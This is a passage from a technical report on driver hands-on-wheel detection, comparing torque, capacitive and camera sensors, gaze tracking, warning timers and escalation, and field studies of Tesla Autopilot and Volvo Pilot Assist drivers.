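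The electronics can measure the zones in turn. The patent *Sensor arrangement for capacitive position detection of a hand*, published by USPTO.report, describes a version that activates one sensor at a time and connects the others to ground. Software can then evaluate the readings together. The patent *Device and method for detecting a hand grasp with a two-zone sensor* describes comparing the readings from both zones with pairs of thresholds and interpolating between the pairs, so that the reading needed from one zone depends on the reading from the other.

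If the zones cover the front and back of the rim, a hand wrapped around it covers both, while a thigh or a flat palm covers mainly one. A rule that requires both would reject the thigh, but it would also warn a driver who rests a palm on top of the wheel without gripping it. That warning would be false only if the carmaker wants the sensor to detect touch rather than grip.

### A neural-network detector

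Hollmer and Fischer, at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, tried to replace the threshold with machine learning. They wanted a detector that worked for any driver without calibration and responded within 200 milliseconds.

Their mat formed part of a resonant circuit, which oscillates at a frequency set by its coil and its capacitance:

f = 1 / (2π × √(L × (Ck + Cs)))

L is the inductance of the coil, Ck the capacitance of a fixed capacitor and Cs the capacitance of the mat. A hand raises Cs, which lowers the frequency. With a fixed capacitor of 500 pF and the 443 pF mat from the earlier example, a bare-handed grip would lower the frequency by about 10%, and a gloved one by less than 3%.

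Hollmer and Fischer collected training data by touching and releasing the wheel at marked points for five seconds at a time. They recorded 30 minutes of touches with each of two fingers, four fingers and two hands, covering the front, back, inside and outside of the rim. A reading every 2 milliseconds gave about 2.7 million values. They compared three models, each of which received the latest 100 values, or 200 milliseconds of signal. A time delay neural network treats those values as one fixed input, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a memory from one reading to the next, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

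On raw capacitance, every version of the three models scored above 99%. But raw values have to be scaled to the driver's highest reading, which is not known in advance, so Hollmer and Fischer switched to the rate of change of capacitance. The best LSTM then reached 99.86%, the best random forest 99.79% and the best time delay network 99.08%. They chose the time delay network because it needed only 0.15 milliseconds per decision, against 0.6 for the smallest LSTM, and trained in about one minute instead of 21. However, the smallest LSTM would also have been fast enough to finish between two readings, and it was more accurate.

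Those percentages overstate how well the detector finds hands. Software had labelled the training data by looking for sudden jumps in the capacitance signal, so a touch too faint to cause a jump would not have received a hands-on label. The detector did worse in a practical test, with the network running on a microcontroller, in which Hollmer and Fischer touched each point ten times. It never detected two fingers on the inside of the rim, where the seam holds them further from the mat, and it detected four fingers there at most seven times out of ten. It also had trouble with two-finger and four-finger touches at six o'clock and, to a lesser extent, at three and nine o'clock, probably because the spokes join the rim there. At ten and two o'clock it detected every touch except those on the inside. It also detected every full grip with one or two hands.

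The bottom of the wheel is therefore a weak spot for this detector as well as for torque sensing.

Two-finger touches took 108 to 294 milliseconds to register, so some missed the 200-millisecond target, while four-finger touches took 74 to 94 milliseconds. Releases always registered within 60 milliseconds, much faster than with JTEKT's torque detector.

Hollmer and Fischer conclude that the system worked independently of driver and environment. Their tests hardly support a claim that broad, because they report no comparison between drivers and no trials with gloves, water or a moving car. Using the rate of change is also a limitation, because a hand at rest produces no change. The detector therefore has to store its last decision, and if it misses a touch, it won't detect the hand until the hand moves.

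Other researchers have used capacitance to label the training data for a different detector. *Deep Learning-Based Driver's Hands on/off Prediction System Using In-Vehicle Data* describes a wheel covered in copper wire and tape, connected to a small capacitive sensor that labels each moment as hands on or off. Because the copper is outside the leather and the seam, the setup is probably more sensitive than a production wheel.

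### The Volvo Cars thesis

Kudale and Zhou wrote their thesis because Volvo Cars wanted to know whether other industries had better ways of sensing a hand. They consider capacitive sensing practical and effective, but list conditions that can interfere with it, including gloves, moisture, dirt, temperature changes, light fingertip contact, hand position, metal objects and the brief loss of contact when a driver shifts grip.

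One proof of concept used conductive foam, which might detect both whether a hand is present and how hard it squeezes. A single wire in the foam carried signals at a series of frequencies, and an Arduino hobby microcontroller recorded the response at each. The readings are counts with no physical unit.

| Condition | Reading |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 195–202 |
| Pressed between bare fingers | 105–115 |
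| Metal plate about 1 mm away | 211–215 |
| Held between two metal plates | 212–227 |
| Thick gloves | Rose from 200 to 450 |
| Very thick gloves | Rose from 200 to 270 |

Bare fingers lowered the reading and metal raised it, which suggests that a sweep of frequencies could help distinguish a hand from a metal object. But gloved fingers raised the reading even more than metal did, so software that looked for a drop would fail to detect a gloved driver's hands. The simple plate model doesn't predict this either, because a glove should weaken the effect of the fingers without reversing it.

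The rig may be part of the explanation, since Kudale and Zhou call it flimsy and say that loose connections sometimes made the values drift. They tested a piece of foam on a bench, not Volvo's production mat, and judged the results by eye. The readings show that different kinds of contact produce different signals in this kind of sensor, but they are little help in estimating how often a car would misjudge whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.

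### Covers, cans and laptops

Carmakers warn owners about some of these limits. Kia's owner's manual page *Steering Wheel Grip Sensor* tells drivers not to modify the wheel's covering or let the wheel touch electronic devices, such as laptops and tablets, or metal objects, such as tumblers and drink cans. It also advises against too much moisture, for example from wet tissues, spilled water or steam cleaning. Gloves, covers and steering knobs may stop the sensor from detecting a driver who is holding the wheel.

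An aftermarket wheel cover reduces the capacitance as a glove does, but it stays on for every trip. A 3 mm cover with a relative permittivity of 3 would cut the capacitance of the bare-handed grip in the earlier example from 221 to about 63 pF.

Objects can cause the opposite error. Hollmer and Fischer explain that a conductive object raises the capacitance by shortening the distance the field has to cross, while a non-conductive one does so by raising the permittivity around the rim. EE World reports that a simple capacitive sensor can register a piece of fruit or a plastic water bottle wedged into the wheel as a hand.

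Electronic devices contain metal and also emit electrical noise. If a tablet or its charger emits at the frequency the sensor uses, the chip may measure that noise as part of the current from the rim. A chip with several frequencies to choose from, such as the AS8579 with four, lets the carmaker avoid a band known to be noisy, but the carmaker cannot anticipate every device an owner brings into the car.

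### Contact that is not a steering hand

The sensor measures the effect of a conductive body close to the rim, so it cannot recognise a hand as such. A knee, forearm or stomach is also conductive. *Body-Area Capacitive or Electric Field Sensing for Human Activity Recognition* (2024), a survey of the wider field, notes that action by any part of the body changes the signal in active capacitive sensing. Kudale and Zhou include steering with the knee among the cases a good detector should reject.

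Sensing zones and better classification may filter out many of these contacts, but a real hand that touches the rim without holding it is ambiguous in principle, because a capacitive sensor should report contact in that case too. JTEKT's engineers preferred torque sensing for this reason.

Mercedes-Benz made the hands-on check easier to satisfy by dropping the steering movement, but contact alone gives no evidence that the driver is steering. Even a driver gripping the wheel with both hands may only be following it as lane centring turns it.

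### What a functional-safety grade covers

Suppliers often advertise a functional-safety grade for their hands-on sensors. These grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), come from ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Infineon specifies the AS8579 and the AS8580 for ASIL B.

The grade concerns what happens when the electronics malfunction. The AS8579 has twelve built-in diagnostics, which check for problems such as a supply voltage outside its limits, a missing clock signal, a short circuit between two sensing lines, or a measurement channel stuck at its maximum. They matter because a broken sensor that indicated "hands on" without signalling a fault would defeat the check. But none of them tests whether the object touching the wheel is a hand. If a driver wedges an orange into the rim,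 the chip measures the capacitance correctly and every diagnostic passes. ISO 26262 doesn't cover a system's nominal performance (ISO, 2018), so a high grade doesn't show that a sensor detects hands well.

A different standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault, because a system's specification or performance falls short. It also covers misuse that a carmaker could reasonably foresee. It would plausibly apply when a sensor reads a wet rim as a hand or when a driver steers with a knee. The standard offers guidance on design and testing but does not grade sensors.

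ISO 21448 also excludes deliberate deception, which ISO classes as feature abuse. The scope of the final draft, which appears in GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles*, gives the example of a substitute hand used to fool the hands-on-wheel check. A device like the one in the Wang case is therefore outside the scope of ISO 21448. ISO 26262 does not cover it either, because the deceived sensor is working as designed.

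## Cameras, and combining them with wheel sensors

A knee or a wedged object can register as a hand on both torque and capacitive sensors, because neither identifies what is touching the wheel, which a cabin camera can often show. Some camera systems find the driver's hands in the image and judge whether they are on the wheel. Others estimate where the driver is looking and use that instead of checking the hands. Greer (2023) observed that commercial hand-monitoring systems worked without cameras, so most of the evidence on finding hands with cameras comes from research prototypes. Gaze tracking, by contrast, is already in production cars.

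### Finding the hands in an image

The software has to locate the hands and the rim and judge whether they touch. A neural network marks the regions of the image that contain a hand. *Driver Hand Localization and Grasp Analysis* (2018) describes a system that then picks out the pixels belonging to each hand and classifies the hand as holding the wheel, a mobile phone, or neither.

Locating the rim is easier because the camera is fixed, so software can store where the rim appears in the image. If the driver adjusts the steering column, the software has to find the rim again, for example by looking for an ellipse, the shape of a circle viewed at an angle.

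Contact is the hard part. The obvious test is whether the hand and the rim overlap in the image, but an ordinary image has no depth. A point at sideways distance X, height Y and distance Z from the camera appears at

x = f × X / Z and y = f × Y / Z

where f is the focal length of the lens. Only the ratios matter, so a hand anywhere on the line between the camera and the rim covers the same pixels as a hand on the rim. If the rim is 90 cm from the camera and the hand hovers 10 cm in front of it, the hand looks only an eighth larger than it would on the wheel (90 / 80 = 1.125). Hands differ in size by more than that from one driver to the next. Morvillier, Prat and Aloui (2022), in *A Camera-Based System to Detect Driver Hands on the Steering Wheel*, call this a common problem with camera systems and designed their network to handle it. The network also counts the hands on a tablet, since a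 driver may prop one on the wheel.

A depth camera addresses the problem more directly because it measures the distance to each point. *HandyNet* (2018) locates the driver's hands in three dimensions from depth images, so software can calculate how far each hand is from the wheel. It also identifies objects in the hands. *Hands on Wheel Classification Based on Depth Images and Neural Networks* (2020) describes a University of Wuppertal system that uses a depth camera in the roof module, looking down on the driver and the wheel.

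Newer systems often replace the separate steps with one network that classifies a whole video clip. Researchers at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania and two Nigerian universities took this approach in *Enhancing Driver Monitoring Systems Based on Novel Multi-Task Fusion Algorithm* (2025). They used a public dataset of 30 drivers, filmed in real cars and in a simulator by separate cameras for the body, face and hands. Their network classified 60-frame clips by whether the driver had both hands on the wheel, only the left, only the right, or neither. It was right 92.37% of the time on drivers not in its training data, and scored 90.06% and 89.77% on two other public datasets.

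Those results are good for a research model but may not be good enough for a warning system. At 30 frames per second a clip lasts two seconds, so a 7.6% error rate would give about 137 wrong judgements in an hour of driving, out of 1,800 clips. Some of these would not matter, because a system that confuses the left hand with the right can still tell that a hand is on the wheel. A timer would also filter out isolated errors. However, the test drivers came from a tenth of the data, so there were probably only about three of them. Errors rose by roughly a third on the other two sets, which had fewer camera angles as well as different drivers.

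Camera systems can also record what a free hand is doing, which no wheel sensor can. *Driver-Net* (2025) uses a camera behind the driver's shoulder to determine whether one or both hands are on the wheel and, if not, where they are (for example, on the gear lever) and for how long. A second camera measures the angle of the head and a third films the body from the side. The system classified the driver's readiness to take over with 95.8% accuracy, but this figure does not measure how well it detects hands on the wheel, and all the data came from a real Jaguar inside a driving simulator.

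### What limits a camera's view of the hands

A car usually has one cabin camera, and its position determines what it captures. Greer points out that a camera with a good view of the eyes has a poor view of the hands, and vice versa. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* gives the usual place for a hand camera as near the central mirror, looking down at the driver. Ford instead puts the Mustang Mach-E's camera on top of the steering column, facing the driver. In an image stored by one of these cameras, the steering wheel was entirely out of frame, so better software could not check for hands on the wheel from that position.

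Even a well-placed camera sometimes fails to capture the hands. A sleeve, a forearm or a tablet can cover them, and the driver's own arms may hide a hand resting at the bottom of the wheel, where torque sensing and Hollmer and Fischer's capacitive detector also did worst. Low sun can wash out part of the image. At night an ordinary camera records very little, so carmakers commonly add infrared lamps, whose light the driver cannot see.

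Networks can also perform poorly when moved from one car to another. Celona (2026) reports that those trained in laboratories, simulators or a single vehicle frequently fail when the interior, the driver's posture or the camera angle differs from the training data. A carmaker can collect new recordings for every car model it sells, but drivers' clothes, seat positions and habits will still vary more than the recordings do.

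Finally, an image shows where a hand is but not how hard it is holding the wheel. Fingers curled around the rim look much the same whether they are gripping it or resting on it while lane centring turns the wheel. A capacitive mat has the same limitation, but a camera can also show that the object is a hand.

### Gaze tracking in place of a hands check

A gaze tracker estimates the position and angle of the head and the angle of the eyes within it. Adding the two angles gives the direction of gaze. If a driver reads a screen 30 degrees to the right by turning the head 10 degrees and the eyes another 20, software that measures only the head detects a 10-degree turn and may well count the driver as looking at the road. David Zuby of IIHS told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that some cameras in cars can detect where the eyes are looking, while others detect only which way the face is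 pointing.

The software then extends the gaze direction from the eyes into the cabin and checks which zone it reaches. Ford counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze reaches the windshield. Its other zones include the instrument cluster, the upper and lower parts of the centre screen, the side windows and the footwells.

The estimate has an error that grows with distance:

error in position = distance × tan(error in angle)

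The NTSB gives the maximum error of the Mach-E's tracker as 4.1 degrees. At the edge of the windshield zone, 36 inches from the driver's eyes, that is about 2.6 inches (6.6 cm), small enough for the tracker to distinguish the road from the centre screen. At 50 metres down the road, it is about 3.6 metres, the width of a motorway lane, so the tracker could not distinguish a look at a stopped car ahead from a look at the traffic beside it.

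"Eyes forward" therefore means only that the driver's gaze passed through the windshield. The driver may be looking at a billboard, or at something closer than the glass, such as a phone held at the top of the wheel. Even a driver who looks at a stopped car may not notice that it is stopped, especially if the glance lasts a fraction of a second. Measuring gaze angle more accurately would not solve that last problem, because it depends on how the driver processes what they see.

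Gaze tracking still has a strong advantage over a hands check because it can detect when a driver who is holding the wheel looks down to read a message. A driver has to look at the road before responding to it, and gaze tracking gives direct evidence of whether the driver is looking.

### Ford's two modes

BlueCruise checks both torque and gaze in its hands-required mode, but only gaze in its hands-free mode. To start either mode, the driver must be looking at the road and applying some torque to the wheel, and the car must be centred in a lane with markings on both sides.

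The torque at the start of hands-free mode shows only that someone was pushing on the wheel at that moment. After that, the driver may keep holding the wheel, and can steer within the lane without switching the mode off, but the car doesn't check for this. Torque matters again only when the car leaves hands-free mode. In ten minutes of data from one Mach-E, the car changed to hands-required mode twice, each time with a message to put hands on the wheel, and registered torque within two seconds.

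The gaze check is the same in both modes. The system counts the driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but the count resets if the tracker registers a forward gaze for as little as 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole trip without getting a warning, with eyes on the road 4% of the time. Because the weakness is in the timer rather than the camera, software could instead add up the time spent looking away over several glances, as Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, requires for its top ratings.

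Ford designed the camera to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment by alcohol. Its cars have a separate feature that looks for signs of drowsiness in the driver's steering, but it works only in manual driving because lane centring takes away the steering movements it needs.

The NTSB found faults in the gaze check but still considers checking both torque and gaze an improvement on checking torque alone. This judgement applies only to hands-required mode.

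### Tesla's change from torque to the cabin camera

From the introduction of Autopilot, its first partial automation system, Tesla checked drivers by the torque they applied to the steering wheel, according to Cristovao in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*. The check sometimes gave attentive drivers false warnings. Tesla later began to use the cabin camera as well.

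The camera became the main check in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that follows a route through city streets as well as motorways. Despite the name, it is Level 2 (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). According to the 2024 release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, the system relied mainly on the camera when it had a clear view of the driver's eyes and arms, there was enough light, and the driver was looking forward without sunglasses. Otherwise it relied mainly on torque.

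Tesla's instructions to drivers changed more slowly. In April 2025, the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the Model S manual still told drivers that they must keep their hands on the wheel. By May 2026, the chapter's US edition told them to remain attentive and be ready to take over. A Dutch manual for the Model 3 gives the same instruction. But Tesla still requires hands on the wheel in the 2012–2020 Model S, probably because those cars have no cabin camera.

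Under the May 2026 rules, the camera monitors attention even when the driver wears sunglasses, and the car warns a driver who repeatedly looks away or holds a phone. Torque is now a backup. If the camera lacks a clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the car periodically prompts the driver to apply slight force to the wheel. The manual does not require hands on the wheel when the camera can see them, so the prompt is probably meant to check that they are not busy with something else.

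Tesla has kept changing how it uses the camera to monitor drivers. Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026) reports that version 14.3.3 of Full Self-Driving, which arrived in June, tracks the eyes more precisely. Cole's *Tesla rolls out V15 Full Self-Driving with Reality View* (2026) reports that the company began rolling out version 15 in November.

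The change removes most of the false warnings that a light grip used to cause. But when the camera can't see the driver, the car falls back on torque, and a weight on the wheel can satisfy a torque check. Someone could try to defeat the system by blocking the camera's view and then adding a weight.

### What each method registers

The table compares the three methods for six driver states. The camera column assumes a camera with a view of the whole wheel. A camera that tracks only gaze would give the same result in every row if the driver's gaze stayed the same.

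| Driver state | Torque | Capacitance | Camera with a view of the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Hands on | Hands on | Hands on |
| Light, still grip | Often hands off (wrong) | Hands on, unless gloves or a small contact area weaken the signal | Hands on |
| Hand near the rim, not touching | Hands off | Hands off, or hands on with a low threshold (wrong) | May register hands on (wrong) |
| Forearm or knee against the rim | Hands on if it pushes (wrong) | Hands on if the contact is large enough (wrong) | Hands off, if it recognises the limb |
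| Object on the wheel | Hands on if its weight turns the wheel (wrong) | Hands on if it raises the capacitance enough (wrong) | Hands off, unless the object hides the rim |
| Hands off | Hands off, except on some rough roads | Hands off, except on some wet rims | Hands off |

A torque sensor that ignores a light grip is wrong only if the carmaker wants to detect a hand. JTEKT's engineers want to detect steering, so by their standard the sensor is working correctly.

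Torque and capacitance sensors tend to fail together when a forearm, a knee or an object is on the wheel, while a camera fails mainly when nothing is touching the wheel. Adding a camera to a wheel sensor therefore helps more than adding a second wheel sensor, at least for spotting a substitute for a hand. Morvillier and colleagues also argue that using the camera and wheel sensors together would make a car harder to trick.

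### Rules for combining the signals

Software that receives several signals needs a rule for when they disagree. The simplest rules count the driver's hands as on the wheel if any sensor detects them, or only if all sensors do. The any-sensor rule reduces false warnings, because every sensor has to miss the hands before the car warns. But it also misses more releases, because a false detection by one sensor is enough to prevent a warning. The all-sensors rule has the opposite effect.

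Suppose, with invented error rates, that the sensors make their mistakes independently of each other.

| Rule | Hands off, but the car registers them as on | Hands on, but the car registers them as off |
|---|---|---|
| Torque alone | 5% | 40% |
| Capacitance alone | 2% | 3% |
| Camera alone | 8% | 8% |
| Any of the three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| At least two of the three | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| All three | Under 0.1% | 46.5% |

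Requiring all three sensors to detect hands would make the car unusable, because torque sensing misses so many relaxed hands. The majority rule gives more false warnings than capacitance alone. Adding a weak sensor can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

Assuming that the sensors' errors are independent also makes the majority rule look more reliable than it is. A bottle wedged into the wheel can trigger both the torque and capacitance sensors, which would then outvote a camera that correctly found no hand. Adding a sensor whose errors are independent of the others' helps much more than adding one with the same weakness.

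Carmakers can give the signals different roles. Ford's hands-required mode warns if either torque, a sign of contact, or gaze, a sign of attention, is missing. Tesla's rule switches between signals depending on how well the camera can see. The patent *Driver Attention And Hand Placement Systems And Methods* describes a system that pairs a wheel sensor with a camera and compares the camera's images with stored images of hand positions. If torque dropped to zero in such a system, the camera could check for a light grip before the car warned the driver.

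Another approach replaces yes-or-no votes with a score. The Kaunas researchers gave each action, gaze direction and hand position a danger value, D, and multiplied it by the probability, P, that the network assigned to it. The sum for the hands is

S(hands) = P₁ × D₁ + P₂ × D₂ + …

over the four hand positions. The sums for the actions and the gaze work the same way, and the total is their weighted average, with equal weights by default. Software then averages the latest totals and triggers an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The best threshold they tested was 0.5.

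Suppose "no hands" has a danger value of 3, the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and everything else scores zero. The hands score is then 2.7 and the total is 0.9. If the software averages the last five totals, the average rises to 0.18, 0.36 and then 0.54, so the alarm comes at the third reading after the driver lets go. The score can allow for a driver who takes a hand off the wheel and looks down briefly to change gear. Its danger values are judgements about risk, guided by an ISO document on distracting tasks. The researchers tested the method on recorded clips and did not test whether it prevents crashes.

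Nakade and colleagues consider capacitance the better signal for deciding that the driver's hands are off the wheel, and torque the better one for deciding that the driver is steering. This suggests that a car could use capacitance to decide when to warn the driver, but wait for torque before handing over the steering.

Combining a torque sensor with a contact sensor gives four possible readings instead of two. If both signals are present, the driver is probably steering. Contact without torque suggests a resting hand, which is acceptable during lane centring but not for a handover. If neither is present, the car should warn the driver. Torque without contact is ambiguous because it could come from a gloved hand, a plastic object hung on the rim or a rough road, so a camera would help most in this case.

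Nakade and colleagues also object that capacitive sensors in the rim do not meet automotive functional safety standards. Suppliers have since offered sensing chips specified for ASIL B, but a chip's grade does not cover the whole chain from the mat to the warning. The grade a carmaker needs also depends on whether the car uses the signal for a message or for a handover.

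## Hands-on warnings and how drivers adapt to them

A hands-on sensor takes many readings a second, and drivers would not tolerate a warning after every low one. The software therefore filters the readings to decide whether the hands are on or off, times how long they have been off, and then issues a series of alerts, each harder to ignore than the last.

### From a reading to the first alert

The filter works over a second or two. JTEKT's torque detector, for example, took just under two seconds to report hands off.

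The warning timer is longer than the filter's delay. It starts when the hands-on signal disappears, resets when the signal returns, and triggers the first alert if it reaches its limit. In Ford's hands-required mode the limit is 15 seconds, which is also the longest delay allowed by the United Nations regulation that JTEKT designed for. A carmaker working to a legal limit has to start the timer at the last sign of a hand, because waiting for the filter's result would delay the warning by a second or two.

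In 15 seconds, a car travels 500 metres at 120 km/h and about 760 metres at 113 mph, the top speed of Ford's hands-required mode. At either speed, a driver who lets go 400 metres before a stopped lorry would reach it before the first alert.

A shorter timer would warn sooner but also produce more false warnings. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attentive driver with a light grip pushes the wheel at random moments, and that a push hard enough for a torque sensor to detect comes once every four seconds on average. A timer of T seconds would then give its first false warning after an average of 4 × (e^(T/4) − 1) seconds.

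| Timer | Distance at 120 km/h | Average time between false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 333 m | 45 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 500 m | 2 minutes 46 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 m | 2 hours |

Drivers do not push on the wheel at random, but the table shows why a carmaker using a weak sensor has to wait a long time before warning the driver. A sensor that reliably detects a resting hand would let the carmaker warn much earlier without annoying drivers who are holding the wheel.

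### What a brief touch resets

If any detected contact resets a 15-second warning timer, a driver can touch the wheel for one second, let go for just under 15 seconds, and repeat this for the whole trip without getting an alert. The driver's hands would be on the wheel about 6% of the time, and at 120 km/h the car would travel about half a kilometre between touches.

The check still has some value for such a driver. Each touch shows that someone was awake and able to reach the wheel at that moment, and a driver who falls asleep or collapses will stop touching it and set off the alerts. But a touch gives no evidence about the previous 15 seconds or where the driver was looking at any point.

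Carmakers could adapt Euro NCAP's rule on repeated glances away from the road to cover hands off the wheel. According to the NTSB, the rule requires a car to warn the driver after a total of 10 seconds looking away within any 30, and the driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. A version for hands would catch a driver who touches the wheel for only a second at a time and has their hands off it for at least 28 seconds out of every 30. With a torque sensor, it would also warn many drivers who hold the wheel loosely, so it suits capacitive sensing or a camera better.

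### Escalation, slowdown and lockout

Most carmakers begin with a quiet visual alert to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. If the driver does not respond, the car adds sound, and sometimes vibration or a tug of the brakes. This sequence is called escalation. On the 2020 Tesla Model 3, Mueller and colleagues recorded four phases, labelled A1 to A4. The lengths in the table come from sequences that went beyond the first phase.

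| Phase | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a message to apply slight turning force, a flashing blue light | Nothing | 13.2 seconds |
| A2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | 3.0 seconds |
| A3 | As in A2, with the flashing still speeding up | Two short tones | 8.9 seconds for A3 and A4 together |
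| A4 | Large red icon and a message that Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring, is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | (included above) |

In A4 the car also slows down. The 13 silent seconds of A1 are in addition to the time the car waited before showing the first alert. Both that wait and the sequence of alerts varied with the driver's behaviour and the road, and three times the car went straight from A1 to A4.

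A silent alert works only if the driver sees it. Someone reading a phone in their lap may miss all of A1, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 440 metres. Early experiments for NHTSA tested ways to get distracted drivers to look up and to hand control back to them. The most effective strategies included a non-visual signal. The UK government's review of 59 studies, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, also recommends feedback through several senses.

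Carmakers differ most in the last step of their warning sequences. Kia's system shows a message, then a red steering wheel with a sound, and then activates its Emergency Stop function. If a driver looks away for five seconds, Ford's system starts a series of warnings that builds up to a continuous sound with vibration. If the driver still does not look up, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop where it cannot detect the lane lines.

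Volvo's Pilot Assist, at least in the 2017 S90, switched itself off after a last sustained signal. IIHS objects to this design in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) because nobody is steering if the driver is incapacitated. Most systems that slow the car keep lane centring on while they do it.

A lockout prevents the driver from turning the automation back on for a set time or until the next time the car starts. It targets drivers who hear the warnings and ignore them. Mueller and colleagues cite survey work in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts far more. They therefore expected that, with experience, drivers would let their attention lapse more often but recover before the sequence reached a lockout.

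### Fourteen first-time Autopilot users

To test this, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used recordings of 14 people who had never driven with partial automation. Each used a 2020 Model 3 as their own car for a month. The drivers, 12 of them men, were 25 to 58 years old. They began with half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

Cameras filmed the driver's face and seat area, the central screen and the road ahead. Annotators coded the video frame by frame, from 10 seconds before each alert sequence to 10 seconds after it, recording where the driver was looking, how many hands were touching the wheel and what else the driver was doing. They counted any touch, however loose, as a hand on the wheel.

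The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Of these, 3,786 ended in the first phase, and the other 72 escalated. Autopilot locked drivers out 16 times. One driver accounted for 12 of those lockouts and three others for the remaining four.

| Week | Alerts that ended in the first phase, per 1,000 miles | Average length of those alerts | Escalated sequences per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
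|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 3.45 seconds | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 3.00 seconds | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 3.00 seconds | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 3.08 seconds | 1.5 | 1 |

The rates and lengths are estimates from statistical models that account for differences between drivers. By the fourth week, first-phase alerts were 26% more frequent than in the first week, and escalated sequences were 64% less frequent.

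Drivers became quicker at stopping an alert, but not at getting a hand back to the wheel. When both hands were off the wheel as an alert began, drivers took 2.77 seconds to put one back in week 1 and 2.81 seconds in week 4. The shorter alerts probably came from other cases, such as drivers who already had a hand on the wheel and learned to nudge it sooner.

Drivers ended two thirds of the alerts by moving the steering wheel, in 126 cases with a knee or another body part instead of a hand. They ended another 14% by turning one of the scroll wheels on the steering wheel, which Autopilot treated as a sign that their hands were on the wheel.

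Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel around first-phase alerts rose by 33 percentage points. Off-road glances and activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, each rose by 9 points. Drivers who let go again after an alert did so 1.6 seconds after it ended, on average, and this interval shrank by about 1.1 seconds over the month.

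### Warnings to drivers who were holding the wheel

In 52% of the first-phase alerts with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel beforehand, so the warning was false. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the beginning of 80% of alerts in week 1 but 43% in week 4. New users may have found that a quick nudge stopped the reminders while resting a hand on the wheel did not, and concluded that there was no point in keeping a hand there. The study was not designed to test that explanation.

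The false warnings also made attentive drivers who were already holding the wheel look away from the road for no benefit. The Model 3 shows everything on one screen beside the steering wheel, so a driver has to look there to read the message. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road before a first-phase alert and 56% during it, while their glances at the screen rose from 12% to 32%.

Yet the torque sensor's failure to register a light touch sometimes caught drivers who were badly disengaged. Nine of the 16 lockouts had usable video of the hands, and in eight of those the driver was touching the wheel when the first alert appeared. A capacitive sensor might have registered that touch and given no alert. The torque sensor required a movement, which the driver failed to make through a long series of alerts. Requiring an action tests whether the driver is responsive, which detecting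 contact alone does not. Nine cases, probably most of them from one person, are too few to show how often this happens.

In five of the 16 trips, the driver tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, twice within two seconds. Mueller and colleagues suggest that drivers may have missed the lockout message or not understood it.

### What has changed since the Autopilot study

The study cars ran twelve software versions, from 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3. The Model 3 already had a cabin camera, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor the driver. IIHS later tested version 2023.7.10 and rated both its driver monitoring and its attention reminders poor (*Partial automation safeguards*).

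Tesla has since made the cabin camera the main check in Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and kept torque sensing as a backup. A driver watching the road with one hand resting on the wheel should now get far fewer reminders than the 14 volunteers did, so the 52% figure no longer applies to those cars.

Drivers can probably adapt to gaze checks as they did to hands-on warnings, by learning how long they can look away before a warning and how short a glance at the road resets the timer. Ford's system allows five seconds of looking away and resets after a 0.2-second glance, which gives drivers ample opportunity to adapt in this way.

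### The Volvo Pilot Assist trials

The Autopilot study covers only the moments around alerts, but a series of trials with Volvo's Pilot Assist covers whole motorway drives, including stretches without warnings. The trials also compare these drives with manual driving by the same people. Like Autopilot at the time, Pilot Assist used a torque sensor and required hands on the wheel.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported the first trial, with ten volunteers, in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. IIHS found errors in the original video coding and recalculated the results, and the corrected figures appear in a notice on its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged and 17 times as likely to have neither hand on the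 wheel. The notice gives both figures as changes since the start of the trial, but a later analysis gives the 17-fold increase as a comparison with manual driving.

The later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covers 29 drivers from the Boston area in three groups. Each driver had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Group A is the original ten, who drove before Volvo changed the software. The ten drivers in Group B drove after a June 2017 update that kept lane centring active on more of the road. The nine in Group C drove after a July 2018 update to the warnings, which added a picture of hands on a wheel, a change from orange to red and repeated sounds.

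In the table, "distracted" means doing something that takes both eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, or using a phone or the car's controls. The percentages are shares of time spent driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads.

| Group and weeks | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted, manual | Distracted, Pilot Assist | Hands off, manual | Hands off, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
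| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
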